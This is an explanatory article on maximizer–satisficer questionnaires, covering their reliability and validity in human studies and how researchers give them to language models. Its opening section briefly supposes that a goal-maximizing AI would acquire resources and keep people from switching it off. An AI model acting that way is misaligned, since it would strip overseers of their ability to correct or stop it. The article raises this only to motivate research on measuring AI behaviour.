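# Maximizer–satisficer questionnaires and whether they work on language models

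## What are maximizers and satisficers, and how can a questionnaire tell them apart?

A maximizer tries to choose the best available option, usually by searching through the alternatives and comparing them. A satisficer takes the first acceptable option they find. The distinction comes from economics, but since 2002 psychologists have used questionnaires to place people somewhere between the two types. More recently, researchers have begun giving psychological questionnaires to large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It is still unclear whether a model's answers about maximizing can be used to predict how it acts.

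The question matters because some arguments about AI risk depend on whether an advanced system acts as a maximizer. A system that pushes a goal as far as it can has a reason to acquire resources and to keep people from switching it off, since both help it further the goal. A system that stops at "good enough" has less reason to do these things, though perhaps still some. Testing for this in behavior means building realistic tasks and running them many times, whereas a questionnaire is quick to run. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that such quick tests can help people deploy models safely, provided the answers predict behavior. Their tests cover risk-taking, honesty, bias and flattery of the user, but not maximizing.

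### Simon's distinction

Herbert Simon, who worked in economics and psychology, introduced the idea in the 1950s as an objection to the standard economic picture of choice, which assumed an "economic man" who knows the options, can work out where each leads, and ranks all the outcomes on one consistent scale. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he wrote that there was no evidence that people perform these computations when a choice is at all complex. He wanted a theory that fit the information and computing power real creatures have.

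Simon's main simplification was to sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory instead of ranking them on a fine scale of value. His example was a house seller who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. This sort treats offers of $16,000 and $25,000 as equal, although the seller would prefer $25,000. Simon defended it by pointing out that offers often come one after another, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. A threshold is then a workable rule even for someone who prefers more money to less. It also reduces the work of choosing. Simon estimated that sixteen moves of chess, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. In the two positions he tried, a player looking for a clearly won position rather than the best one could get by with examining fewer than 100.

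The threshold, or "aspiration level", rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so the chooser doesn't search forever for something that doesn't exist. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) allowed that in the long run a chooser with adjusting thresholds might do as well as an optimal one, once the resources used in searching are counted. He saw satisficing as having the advantage that it requires only a reasonable amount of calculation and works with very incomplete information.

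Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, review more than sixty years of research and find that how well satisficing works depends on the setting. It typically does worse than optimizing when the chooser knows all the options and the odds, but it can beat more complex strategies when nobody can list the possibilities in advance.

Cheek and Schwartz (2016) explain in *On the meaning and measurement of maximization* that Simon thought people in general are satisficers, because a finite mind cannot truly maximize. Psychologists later used the distinction between maximizing and satisficing to describe differences between people. In *Maximizing Versus Satisficing* (2002), Schwartz, Ward and colleagues asked whether some people pursue the best while others settle for good enough, and wrote the 13-item Maximization Scale to find out. If nobody can examine every option, then a "maximizer"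 can only be a person who wants the best (the maximization goal) or who searches unusually widely for it (the maximization strategy), and the two need not go together. Simon's theory also gives no particular reason to expect that a person who searches hard for a job will search hard for a pair of jeans.

### An example with eight options

Suppose a person sees eight options one at a time, worth 62, 71, 80, 74, 93, 68, 77 and 85 points. Each option viewed takes 5 points off the final score, and the person may go back to an earlier option. A satisficer with a threshold of 75 takes the third option and loses 15 points for viewing three, which leaves 65. A maximizer views all eight, takes the 93 and loses 40 points, which leaves 53, a lower score than the satisficer's despite the better option.

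Now add a third chooser, who wants the largest possible payoff after costs and who believes that values fall evenly anywhere between 50 and 100. With 71 in hand, this chooser has a 58% chance of finding something better, by 14.5 points on average, so another look is worth about 8.4 points and easily repays its cost of 5. With 80 in hand, the chance drops to 40% and the average improvement to 10. Another look is then worth only 4, and the third chooser stops at the third option, exactly where the satisficer did. (The fifth option would have netted 68, but nobody could have known that in advance.)

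Stopping early therefore does not by itself reveal the goal. The third chooser is a maximizer in the economist's sense, but an observer could not tell this chooser from the satisficer even with a complete record of what each had looked at. *Search and Satisficing*, a set of lecture slides (Dean, 2017), points out that final choices alone cannot test the satisficing theory if the order of search is unknown, because one can always suppose that the chosen item came first and cleared the threshold. Separating the two choosers requires a change of conditions. If the cost of a look falls from 5 to 1, the third chooser continues past the 80, while a satisficer whose threshold stays at 75 still stops there.

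### From answers to a score

Researchers can get around this difficulty by using a questionnaire to ask people what they are after. The usual format is the agreement item, a statement such as "I never settle for second best" that the respondent rates from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Researchers then average the answers, after reversing the numbers for any item that describes satisficing. A person who answers 6, 3 and 6 to three maximizing items scores 5. Scores fall along a scale, and "maximizer" is only a convenient name for people toward the high end.

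Averaging helps because careless or odd answers to single items partly cancel out. The more they cancel out, the more reliable the questionnaire is, meaning that it gives the same result more consistently. *Reliability and statistical power* (Krajcsi, 2026) defines reliability in the usual way, as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between respondents rather than from noise. If real differences contribute a variance of 3 and noise a variance of 1, reliability is 3/4, or .75. In a more uniform group, with a real variance of 1 and the same noise, reliability drops to .50. A scale may therefore be unable to rank a dozen language models that answer in nearly the same way, even if each one answers fairly consistently.

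The most common index of reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the items of a scale. Under some conditions, it equals the average correlation between two halves of the scale, taken over every possible way of splitting the items. Schwartz and colleagues obtained a respectable alpha of .71 for the Maximization Scale. But alpha also grows with the number of items, and for 13 items, .71 corresponds to an average correlation between items of only about .16.

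Items can form separate clusters even when their average is low like that. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. Each group suggests a different underlying tendency, or factor. A scale might contain one factor for wanting the best, another for searching widely and a third for finding decisions hard. Two people could then have the same total score for different reasons.

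A scale can be reliable without measuring the right thing. Thirteen questions about shoe size would have an excellent alpha but would not help identify maximizers. A scale has construct validity if it measures the trait it is named after, and researchers have to build the case for this from several kinds of evidence. *Self-Report Measures of Procrastination Exhibit Inconsistent Concurrent Validity*, a study of a different trait, requires among other things that a valid scale correlate with traits theoretically related to the one it measures and not with unrelated traits.

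Predictive validity is a narrower kind, the degree to which questionnaire scores predict behavior that the researcher measures separately, in what psychologists call a criterion task. It is the kind that matters most for anyone who hopes to use a questionnaire in place of a behavioral test. For example, the researcher could correlate scores with the number of options each respondent looked at in the eight-option search.

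Noise in either measure weakens that correlation. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, give the standard formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of scale × reliability of criterion)

The correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. If the true correlation between maximizing and search is .40, and the reliability of the scale is .71 and that of the task is .50, the researcher should expect to observe a correlation of .40 × √(.71 × .50), or about .24. According to Hedge and colleagues' figures, a study needs 46 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .40, and 133 to have the same chance of detecting one of .24.

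A task reliability of .50 is a realistic assumption. Hedge and colleagues tested students twice, three weeks apart, on seven common laboratory tasks and found an average reliability of about .45. An impulsivity questionnaire given to the same students had a reliability of .7 to .9. The tasks did worse because experimenters favor tasks on which everyone behaves alike, and such tasks are poor at telling people apart. So when a questionnaire fails to predict behavior on a task, the reason may be that the task is unreliable. But correcting for unreliability does not explain every weak result. With the same reliabilities, an observed correlation of .05 would imply a true correlation of only about .08.

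### Giving the questionnaire to a language model

The procedure for a language model is much the same as for a person. The researcher sends the model instructions, a statement and the response scale, and records the number that comes back. Because models generate text partly at random, the same prompt can produce a 5 one time and a 6 the next. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, therefore advises researchers to run the complete questionnaire many times, each time in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. Between 5 and 100 runs may be enough, or the researcher can continue until the average reaches a chosen precision, such as within 0.2 on a five-point scale. The model's score is the average across runs, and the spread shows how consistent that score is.

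In *The Personality Illusion*, a study of general personality traits, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) collected 27 answers to every item. They used three versions of the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation), three settings of temperature (which controls how random the output is) and three runs of each combination.

A single answer from a model is weak evidence even about its other answers, judging by *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), which also covers general psychological questionnaires. When 50 models were given three items twice in identical form, the two answers matched only 70.5% of the time. Averages were much more consistent. Over 35 items that appeared in more than one questionnaire, the models' average answers on the two occasions correlated at .915.

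Lin also recommends rewording the items, since a model's training data may include the published scale and the model may be reproducing familiar text. Lin is suspicious of very high internal consistency, because a model that sees its earlier answers can make its later ones fit them. In people, such consistency would usually count in the scale's favor.

Researchers must also decide whether to give the model a persona. Without one, the answers describe the assistant as its developer trained it. A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a particular character, such as a fussy shopper or a retired nurse. Scores change readily with such instructions, according to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025). Personas turn one model into many respondents who differ from each other, which raises reliability in Krajcsi's sense. However, the scores may then show only how well the model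 can play a part, which isn't evidence about the assistant's own habits.

Any questionnaire records a stated tendency, which is what respondents report about themselves, rather than the revealed tendency that shows in their choices. Economists have long known that the two diverge in people, partly because people describe their ideals or say what sounds good. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model endorses in general terms with its decisions in detailed scenarios. The size of the gap depends on how the questions are asked. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared stated and revealed values (again, not maximizing) in 24 models. The match improved substantially when the models could stay neutral in stating their values, because the researchers could then leave out weak preferences. When the models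 could also abstain from the choices, the correlation fell to around zero or below.

The last decision is whether the model can see its questionnaire answers while it does the criterion task. In a same-session test, the questionnaire and the task are in the same conversation, so the model may act to match its answers. A separate-session test removes the answers before the task begins. Kocielnik and colleagues regard the separate-session test as the one that resembles real use, where a model's statements about itself and its later work are rarely in the same conversation.

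## What does the Schwartz Maximization Scale ask, and what did it first find?

The Maximization Scale was written for people, and the 2002 evidence for it comes from students, health care workers, train passengers and prospective jurors in the United States and Canada. Schwartz and colleagues were mainly interested in happiness. They suspected that having more options makes life worse for people who insist on the best, because these people can never check everything and are left wondering what they missed. They paid less attention to how maximizers search, and most of their evidence on that is self-reported.

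### From 42 statements to 13

Schwartz and colleagues first drafted 33 statements about maximizing and nine about regret. After 82 Swarthmore College students rated all 42, the researchers kept 17 on maximizing and five on regret. They chose these for their reliability and their face validity, which means that a statement appears to measure what it is meant to measure.

They then asked 11 advanced students of psychology or economics, who did not know the purpose of the study, whether each of the 22 statements was about getting the best rather than settling for good enough, or about sensitivity to regret. At least nine students classified each of the five regret statements and 13 of the 17 maximizing statements as intended. Seven did so for each of the other four maximizing statements. This was not a very demanding test, since the students had only two categories to choose from and had to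 put even a statement about finding decisions hard into one of them.

The researchers next ran a factor analysis of answers from 1,747 people in seven samples. Four samples were university students (82, 72, 100 and 401 people). The others were 752 health care professionals at a seminar, 220 people at a train station and 120 people waiting for jury duty. The first analysis produced six factors, two of which contained only two items each. The researchers then dropped four maximizing items that correlated poorly with the total, which left 13. A second analysis produced four factors, one for regret and three for maximizing. The respondents had seen all 17 maximizing items, but this hardly matters, because scores on the 17 and the 13 correlated at .99.

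The Maximization Scale had an alpha of .71, with a range of .60 to .73 in individual samples. The five-item Regret Scale had a slightly lower alpha of .67. Maximization scores were fairly stable over time. In unpublished data that Schwartz and colleagues cite, 102 undergraduates took the scale four times over nine months, and their first scores correlated with the later ones at .81, .82 and .73. This is more stable than an alpha of .71 might suggest, which could happen if the total adds up several habits that are each stable but only loosely related.

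### What the items ask

Six of the 13 items are mostly about looking for alternatives. A typical one is about listening to the car radio: "I often check other stations to see if something better is playing." Others cover channel surfing, watching for better jobs, trying out many relationships and liking ranked lists. The sixth, on fantasizing about a very different life, fits less well, with a loading (the strength of its link to a factor) of .40 on the alternatives factor and .43 on the regret factor.

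Four items are about difficulty. In one, the respondent finds renting videos "really difficult" and struggles to pick the best one, so this item does mention the goal of getting the best. The other three are about finding a gift for a friend, finding clothes one loves and wording a letter, and a respondent could agree with any of them without wanting the best.

The last three items are about standards. Two state them directly, including "No matter what I do, I have the highest standards for myself." The other is about imagining all the possibilities when faced with a choice, including ones that aren't available.

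In 2002, the researchers named only the standards group and described the other two as largely behavioral examples of maximizing. In *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (2004), Schwartz and Ward still presented the video item as an example of seeking out the best option. *A short form of the Maximization Scale* (2008), which Schwartz and Ward wrote with Nenkov, Morrin and colleagues, gave the groups the names that later researchers use, which are alternative search, decision difficulty and high standards.

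### One score from three groups

Across the seven samples, respondents' scores ran from 1.15 to 6.62, with a mean of 3.88. *The Tyranny of Choice*, Schwartz's *Scientific American* article for general readers, gives a rule of thumb that people who average above 4, the midpoint, are maximizers and people below it are satisficers. The median was 3.85, so by that rule more than half of the 1,747 respondents were satisficers. The experiments used different cutoffs. One compared the top and bottom thirds of a group of students, and another split its participants at their own median.

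Although the items fell into three groups, Cheek and Schwartz note that all four original studies used only the total score. This gives the three standards items little weight. Someone who answers 7 to those items and 1 to all the others never settles for second best but doesn't search much or agonize over decisions. They score 2.4, well within the satisficer range. Someone with the opposite answers, who searches constantly and finds every decision hard but has no interest in having the best, scores 5.6.

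Real answers are less extreme, but they show the same imbalance. Schwartz and colleagues report how strongly each item correlated with the rest of the scale. The three lowest correlations, .20, .25 and .28, all belong to the standards items, while the other ten range from .31 to .46. So the statements closest to the definition of a maximizer are the least related to a person's total. Later researchers have disputed whether the three groups belong in one scale, but the single total is still in use. *Taking Decisions Too Seriously* (2022) averaged the same 13 items, with an alpha of .72.

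All 13 items are also worded so that agreement counts toward maximizing, so a person who tends to agree with any statement will score high. Four of the five items on the Regret Scale have the same problem. The exception is "Once I make a decision, I don't look back," which the researchers scored in reverse. Some of the correlation between the two scales may come from this shared wording.

### Are maximizers less happy?

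In Study 1, Schwartz and colleagues compared maximization scores with scores on other questionnaires. Not every sample received every questionnaire, so the number of respondents differs between comparisons.

| Questionnaire | Respondents | Correlation with maximization |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 1,747 | .52 |
| Depression | 1,006 | .34 |
| Happiness | 1,627 | −.25 |
| Optimism | 182 | −.28 and −.25 (two samples) |
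| Self-esteem | 266 | −.30 and −.26 (two samples) |
| Life satisfaction | 100 | −.27 |
| Perfectionism | 220 | .25 |
| Neuroticism | 100 | .16 (not significant) |

Maximizers reported less happiness and more depression, but the relationships were modest. A correlation of −.25 means that maximization scores account for about 6% of the variation in happiness. The correlation with happiness ranged from −.10 among 401 Canadian students to −.34 among 72 Swarthmore students, and it was not statistically significant in two of the six samples. Maximizing was much more closely related to regret.

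Schwartz and colleagues suspected that regret explains part of the link between maximizing and unhappiness. When they included regret in the analysis, the relationship between maximizing and depression weakened from .34 to .19, and the one with happiness from −.25 to −.08. Maximizers may be less happy because they regret more, but the result would also fit if unhappy people both regret more and agree with more of the maximizing items. The researchers advised caution because regret was closely related to the well-being measures and nobody had manipulated it. They also accepted that unhappiness might lead to maximizing, since people who are generally unhappy may blame their choices and try ever harder to choose well.

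Perfectionism served as a check that the scale measured something distinct. Perfectionists tended to score higher on maximizing, but they were no less happy than other people, and the correlation between perfectionism and happiness was slightly positive (r = .12, not significant). This is reasonable evidence that the two scales differ. The evidence that maximizing is distinct from neuroticism is weaker. Schwartz and Ward relied on the lack of a significant correlation, but with only 100 respondents, an observed correlation of .16 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −.04 to .35.

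The content of the items is another reason for caution. People who are unhappy with their lives have an obvious reason to agree that they fantasize about living differently, regardless of how they shop. Nenkov and colleagues found that the standards items had hardly any relationship with regret, happiness, optimism and depression, averaging .08, compared with .23 for the search items and .25 for the difficulty items.

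The claim has held up in a narrower form. Belli, Carrillat and colleagues (2022), in *The wellbeing implications of maximizing*, combined 683 results from 108 papers and 47,245 respondents. They treat the lower well-being of maximizers as established and ask what makes it better or worse. In their data, it helped when people could focus on the process of choosing rather than the outcome. Shim, Shin and Lee (2024) summarize the same meta-analysis in *Maximization strategies in relationship and career enhances life satisfaction through meaning making*. In their summary, searching through alternatives is associated with lower well-being, while wanting the best has a weaker and sometimes positive relationship with it. In their own survey of 264 unmarried South Korean workers in their thirties and forties, however, those who searched more for partners or jobs were slightly more satisfied with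 their lives (r = .23 and .15).

### What shoppers remembered

Study 2 of the 2002 paper comes closest to testing whether maximizers search more. The 401 Canadian students answered questions about their general shopping habits and then recalled a recent purchase that cost either around $5 or around $500. They reported how many products they considered, how long they took to decide, whether they compared themselves with other people and how they felt about what they bought.

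Students with higher maximization scores reported making more comparisons. The standardized regression coefficients, which equal correlations when there is only one predictor, were .31 for comparing products, .17 for comparing themselves with other shoppers and .26 for thinking about what might have been. But one of the questions about comparing products asked whether students like to look at all the stores before buying clothes, which could easily have been an item on the Maximization Scale. A correlation between such similar questions shows that people describe themselves consistently, but it is weak evidence about what they do in stores.

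The questions about a particular purchase are more informative because they concern a specific event. The correlations here were smaller, at .12 for the number of products considered and .18 for the time taken to decide. A correlation of .12 accounts for less than 2% of the variation between students. Maximizers did not report spending more money, but they reported less positive feelings about the purchase (−.16). Most of these patterns remained when the researchers adjusted for the students' general happiness.

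Even these figures depend on memory. A student who thinks of herself as a careful shopper may remember considering six cameras when she looked at three, and the same self-image would raise her maximization score. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledged that the recollections could be biased or incomplete, but Scientific American reported simply that the greatest maximizers compare more products and take longer to decide.

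Maximizers also reported comparing themselves more often with both people who were better off and people who were worse off. Among high scorers, frequent comparison with the better off was associated with more regret and less happiness, but comparison with the worse off had no detectable benefit.

### Working next to a faster or slower peer

Study 3 was a laboratory experiment. The researchers gave the Maximization Scale to 82 students at the University of California, Riverside, and invited 26 from the top third (average score 5.26) and 28 from the bottom third (average score 3.49). Each participant spent 15 minutes solving anagrams beside another student who was secretly working for the researchers. This confederate tracked the participant's pace and handed in either about twice or about half as many solutions. Participants rated their mood and their skill at anagrams before and after the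 task.

Maximizers lowered their rating of their own ability by 1.71 points on a seven-point scale after working beside a faster peer, and raised it by 0.17 after working beside a slower one. Satisficers lowered theirs by 0.79 and raised it by 0.14, and the difference between their two conditions was not significant. Negative mood showed a similar pattern. With a faster peer, it rose by 0.54 points on a five-point scale for maximizers and by 0.12 for satisficers. Positive mood did not show the effect.

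Schwartz and colleagues concluded that social comparison affects maximizers more than satisficers, but their results don't establish this. A significant effect in one group and a nonsignificant effect in another do not show that the groups differ. Beside a faster peer, maximizers and satisficers did not differ significantly in either ability (p about .10) or mood (p about .07). Their full reactions can also be compared by working back from the published statistics. The gap between the faster-peer and slower-peer conditions was 1.88 points for maximizers and 0.93 for satisficers. The difference of 0.95 has a standard error of roughly 0.8, so it could easily have arisen by chance.

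The design is stronger than Study 2's in one respect, because the experimenters controlled the peer's speed and participants reported their reactions on the spot. Those reactions were still self-reported, and the only outcome the experimenters observed directly, the number of anagrams solved, did not differ significantly between maximizers and satisficers. Participants did not search through options or make a choice, so the experiment is about how people react to a comparison rather than how they choose.

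### Bargaining with a computer

The researchers recorded choices in only one of the four studies, Study 4. About seven weeks after filling in the questionnaires, 84 Swarthmore students played an ultimatum game online. In each round, the student had between $8 and $15 and offered part of it to a second player simulated by the computer. If the second player accepted, both kept their shares; otherwise, neither got anything. Students knew they might be paid the result of a round.

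Each student played ten rounds of a standard version and ten of a modified one, in which the student learned after each round the smallest offer that the second player would have accepted. In the standard game, a player who offers $5 and sees it accepted never finds out that $3 would have been enough, so only a rejected offer is obviously a mistake. In the modified game, the player can also regret offering too much. If maximizers are more anxious to avoid regret, they should make lower offers in the modified game.

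Maximizers offered less than half the money more often in the modified game (48.1% of rounds) than in the standard one (35.9%). Satisficers did so less often in the modified game (32.2%) than in the standard one (39.4%), which the researchers had not expected. They suggested that some players may have enjoyed being fair more when they could see that they had passed up a chance to exploit the other player. In their later summary, Schwartz and Ward say only that satisficers "did not show this pattern."

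Across both versions, maximization scores did not predict how often students made low offers (r = .15, not significant). When the researchers analyzed men and women separately, they found a relationship among the 35 men but not among the 47 women. According to the text, men with higher scores made more low offers, but the printed correlation of −.40 has the opposite sign. The groups were small and the researchers made no prediction about gender beforehand, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

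Students also rated their satisfaction after every round. Those with higher maximization scores were less satisfied when their offers were accepted (r = −.31), but not noticeably less satisfied when their offers were rejected (r = −.07). Maximizers were not especially dissatisfied in the modified game, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

The shift in offers is evidence that the score can be related to behavior measured separately, weeks later. But an offer in a bargaining game depends on fairness, competitiveness and guesses about the other player, as well as on wanting the best outcome. The game also involves no search, so it cannot test whether high scorers look at more alternatives or keep looking after finding a good one.

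Schwartz and colleagues wrote that whether maximizers consistently act differently from satisficers "remains to be determined." They left later research to find out whether maximizers examine more options before choosing, look for more information and want more chances to reverse their decisions. Iyengar and colleagues soon contributed a study of students' job searches.

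## Why do the later scales disagree about what maximizing is?

The Maximization Scale adds together answers about wanting the best, searching through alternatives and finding decisions hard. Later researchers mostly agreed that these are different things but disagreed about which count as maximizing. The 11 published scales that Cheek and Schwartz reviewed in 2016 use four different combinations of the three. Researchers developed these scales with people, many of them American psychology students, and none of the evidence below comes from language models.

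### What each scale includes

The first successors appeared in 2008, in the same journal issue. Nenkov and colleagues kept all three parts but used fewer items. In data from 5,200 people in ten earlier samples, six of the original 13 items were only weakly linked to the parts they were supposed to belong to. Their short form has two items for each part. The search items are about checking other radio stations and looking for a better job, the difficulty items are about buying gifts and renting videos, and the standards items are about having the highest standards and never settling for second best.

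Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse (2008), in *Are maximizers really unhappy?*, objected to the content of the original scale. Simon's maximizer pursues the best option, and they saw no connection between that and difficulty in writing letters. They defined maximizing as a "general tendency to pursue the identification of the optimal alternative". Their nine-item Maximizing Tendency Scale keeps the three standards items from the 2002 scale and adds six, including "I am a maximizer" and "I never settle." It has no difficulty items, but two of the nine resemble search items because they concern knowing all one's options and imagining other possibilities.

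Two later teams removed those two items. Weinhardt, Morse and colleagues (2012) cut the Maximizing Tendency Scale to six items in *An item response theory and factor analytic examination of two prominent maximizing tendency scales*, and Dalal, Diab and colleagues (2015) cut it to seven. Both versions measure only high standards and wanting the best.

*The Maximization Inventory* (Turner, Rim and colleagues, 2012) instead left out standards. Its 34 items, chosen from an initial 104, form separate scales for search, decision difficulty and satisficing. A 2015 inventory by Misuraca and colleagues distinguishes "resolute" maximizers, who mostly have high standards, from "fearful" ones, who mostly find decisions hard. It also has two scales for satisficing and two for "minimizing", which means settling for the cheapest product or the least effort.

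| Scale | Items | Standards | Search | Difficulty | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximization Scale (2002) | 13 | Yes | Yes | Yes | One total |
| Short form (2008) | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | A total and three part scores |
| Maximizing Tendency Scale (2008) | 9 | Yes | A little | No | One total |
| Maximization Inventory (2012) | 34 | No | Yes | Yes | Three, one of them for satisficing |
| Revised short form (2012) | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Three |
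| Revised Maximizing Tendency Scale (2012) | 6 | Yes | No | No | One total |
| Maximizing Tendency Scale-7 (2015) | 7 | Yes | No | No | One total |
| Decision Making Tendency Inventory (2015) | 29 | Yes | Yes, split between two scales | Yes | Six |

The labels are not a reliable guide to a scale's content. The item about checking other radio stations is labeled "alternative search" in the short form, "fearful maximizing" in Misuraca and colleagues' inventory, and "want the best" in Richardson and colleagues' 2014 scale. Anyone comparing two studies of maximizing therefore needs to read the items.

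### Two people with the same total

Suppose that Anna and Ben fill in the six-item short form, rating each statement from 1 to 7.

| | Standards | Search | Difficulty | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 7, 7 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 6, 6 | 4 |

Anna insists on the best, seldom looks for alternatives and has little trouble deciding. Ben doesn't mind second best, looks for alternatives a moderate amount and finds choosing hard. Their total scores both fall exactly at the midpoint of the scale.

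Other researchers would separate Anna and Ben, but they disagree about which one is the maximizer. Weinhardt and Dalal measure only standards, on which Anna scores 7 and Ben scores 2, so Anna is the maximizer by their definition. Turner and colleagues keep the search and difficulty parts, on which Anna averages 2.5 and Ben averages 5, which makes Ben the maximizer. Cheek and Schwartz require both the goal of getting the best and a habit of searching for it, so by their definition neither qualifies.

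Nenkov and colleagues advised researchers to look at the three part scores as well as the total. That would show the difference between Anna and Ben, but each part score is noisy because it comes from just two items. Across 12 samples, the average alpha was .67 for standards, .47 for difficulty and .36 for search. Weinhardt and colleagues later found alphas of .31, .57 and .40, in the same order, among 948 students, so even the standards pair is not dependable.

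The short form's total score is not very consistent either, with an average alpha of .47. Nenkov and colleagues still preferred the short form to the original because its items fit the three-part structure better and each part has equal weight. It is easy to add to a large survey, and researchers have since tried it on digital twins, which are language models that answer as a particular real person.

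### Are maximizers unhappy? It depends on the items

The dispute over definitions matters most for the best-known claim about maximizers, that they are less happy than other people. Diab and colleagues gave the original scale and their own to 191 students. Students who scored high on the original were more indecisive (r = .30), more inclined to avoid decisions (.34), more neurotic (.24) and less satisfied with their lives (−.24). On the new scale, these correlations were .05, .08, .01 and .04. Only regret was still related to maximizing, and less strongly (.27 rather than .45). The two scales correlated at just .48, although they share three items.

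The pattern is easier to see in Weinhardt and colleagues' larger sample, because they scored the same 948 students on each version. The table shows how each score correlates with the students' other answers.

| Score | Life satisfaction | Happiness | Depression | Indecisiveness | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale, 13 items | −.05 | −.08 | .15 | .30 | .35 |
| Short form, search | .02 | .04 | .01 | .09 | .17 |
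| Short form, difficulty | −.16 | −.20 | .21 | .48 | .29 |
| Short form, standards | .19 | .14 | −.07 | −.09 | .16 |
| Revised Maximizing Tendency Scale | .29 | .24 | −.12 | −.23 | .03 |

"Maximizers" in this sample are slightly less happy than other people, slightly happier or no different, depending on which score is used. The difficulty items account for most of the link between the original total score and unhappiness. People who say they insist on the best are, if anything, a little happier than average, although the relationship is weak.

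This doesn't mean that wanting the best is good for people. Difficulty items build some distress into the score, because respondents score higher by admitting that they struggle. Items about standards may have the opposite bias, since people who think well of themselves may be readier to agree with a flattering statement like "No matter what I do, I have the highest standards for myself." Cheek and Schwartz suggest that self-esteem and optimism could increase the desire for the best, in which case the happiness would come first.

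The evidence on search is less consistent. Among 61 adults who took Nenkov and colleagues' short form, those who searched more were less satisfied with their lives (−.28) but not noticeably less happy (−.07). Weinhardt and colleagues found neither relationship. In a sample of 370 students, Turner and colleagues' longer search scale had a small positive correlation with happiness (.12). These differences may come from the samples or the items, but two-item scores are too noisy for us to tell which. In the meta-analysis by Belli and colleagues, which covers far more people, those who searched more had lower well-being on average.

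Culture may matter too. *What does it mean to maximize?* (Cheek and Goebel, 2020) reviews studies suggesting that wanting the best goes with good outcomes in the United States but with worse ones in Western Europe and Japan. One of the studies found no negative correlation between maximizing and well-being among Chinese participants.

### Decision difficulty or indecisiveness

Cheek and Schwartz argue that difficulty should not be part of the definition of maximizing. Someone who wants the best of three options will choose easily if one of them is better in every respect. Maximizing often leads to difficulty because real choices are rarely so simple. Difficulty can also lead to maximizing, because a hard choice can make a decision seem important and so make a person search more. But a researcher who counts difficulty as part of maximizing cannot find out how the two affect each other, because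 the score already includes both.

Cheek and Goebel added that psychologists had studied the same trait for decades under the name indecisiveness. In two online studies, they gave people Turner and colleagues' difficulty scale and an established Indecisiveness Scale, and analyzed answers from 336 people in the first study and 279 in the second. The two scales correlated at .85 and .89, or .93 and .95 after correction for unreliability, so the traits are hardly distinguishable. The difficulty scale barely correlated with the seven-item Maximizing Tendency Scale (−.01 and −.07) and correlated only weakly with search (.20 in both studies).

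Earlier studies found correlations of only .40 to .63 between difficulty and indecisiveness. Cheek and Goebel attribute these low correlations mainly to the original scale's difficulty items, which are few and concern particular tasks such as renting videos. In their second study, the two-item version had an alpha of .51, compared with .93 for Turner and colleagues' scale.

The high correlations are partly due to wording. One scale asks whether people "often change [their] mind several times before making a decision" and the other whether they often reconsider their decisions, so we would expect similar answers. But this overlap supports Cheek and Goebel's case more than it weakens it, because two groups of researchers set out to measure supposedly different traits and ended up writing nearly the same questions. When Cheek and Goebel ran a statistical analysis of the items from both scales,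 the main division was between statements that describe difficulty and statements that deny it, not between the two scales.

Among the 279 people in Cheek and Goebel's second analysis, total scores on the original Maximization Scale correlated more strongly with Turner and colleagues' difficulty scale (.58) than with their search scale (.44) or the seven-item measure of wanting the best (.37). If Cheek and Goebel are right, a high score on the Maximization Scale is better evidence that a person is indecisive than that the person wants the best.

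### Can item statistics settle the definition?

Without difficulty, maximizing could still mean wanting the best, searching widely or both. Weinhardt and colleagues tried to improve the scales with item response theory, a method that estimates how well each item separates people who have more of a trait from people who have less. The model they used gives the probability that a person will choose answer *j* or a higher one:

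P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's level of the trait, and b is the level at which a person is as likely to answer *j* or above as to answer below *j*. The item's discrimination, a, determines how quickly the probability of answering *j* or above rises with the trait. If a is 0.6, that probability is 35% for a person one standard deviation below b and 65% for a person one standard deviation above it, so the answer is weak evidence of which person gave it. If a is 2, the probabilities are 12% and 88%.

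Weinhardt and colleagues removed three items from the Maximizing Tendency Scale because each had a discrimination below 1.5 and provided little information at any level of the trait. Two were the search items, with discriminations of 0.59 and 0.75. The third was "No matter what it takes, I always try to choose the best thing," with 1.12. This item is practically a definition of maximizing, and Dalal and colleagues kept it in their version.

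An item's discrimination depends on the items around it, because together they define the trait that the model estimates. In Weinhardt and colleagues' study, the two scales shared three items, answered by the same students. "I never settle for second best" had a discrimination of 1.92 in the Maximizing Tendency Scale but only 0.78 among the three standards items of the original scale. The item about imagining other possibilities showed the opposite pattern, with 0.75 and 2.18. The item about having the highest standards changed less, with 1.99 and 1.33. (The published table swaps the names of the scales, but the number of items shows which is which.) The researchers therefore dropped "second best" from one scale and kept it in the other.

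Nenkov and colleagues had made the opposite choice with the original standards items. They kept "second best" and removed the item about other possibilities, because it had little to do with the other two. Both teams followed reasonable statistical rules but ended up with different ideas of what "high standards" means. This supports Cheek and Schwartz's complaint that researchers have based the definition on the results of factor analysis and similar methods, instead of settling it first and then looking for items to match.

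### Standards alone, or standards and search?

Dalal, Diab and colleagues also had a conceptual argument for leaving search out. In their view, as Cheek and Schwartz report it, maximizers differ from satisficers only in refusing to lower their standards. They regarded searching through alternatives as a sign of a separate trait, a rational decision-making style.

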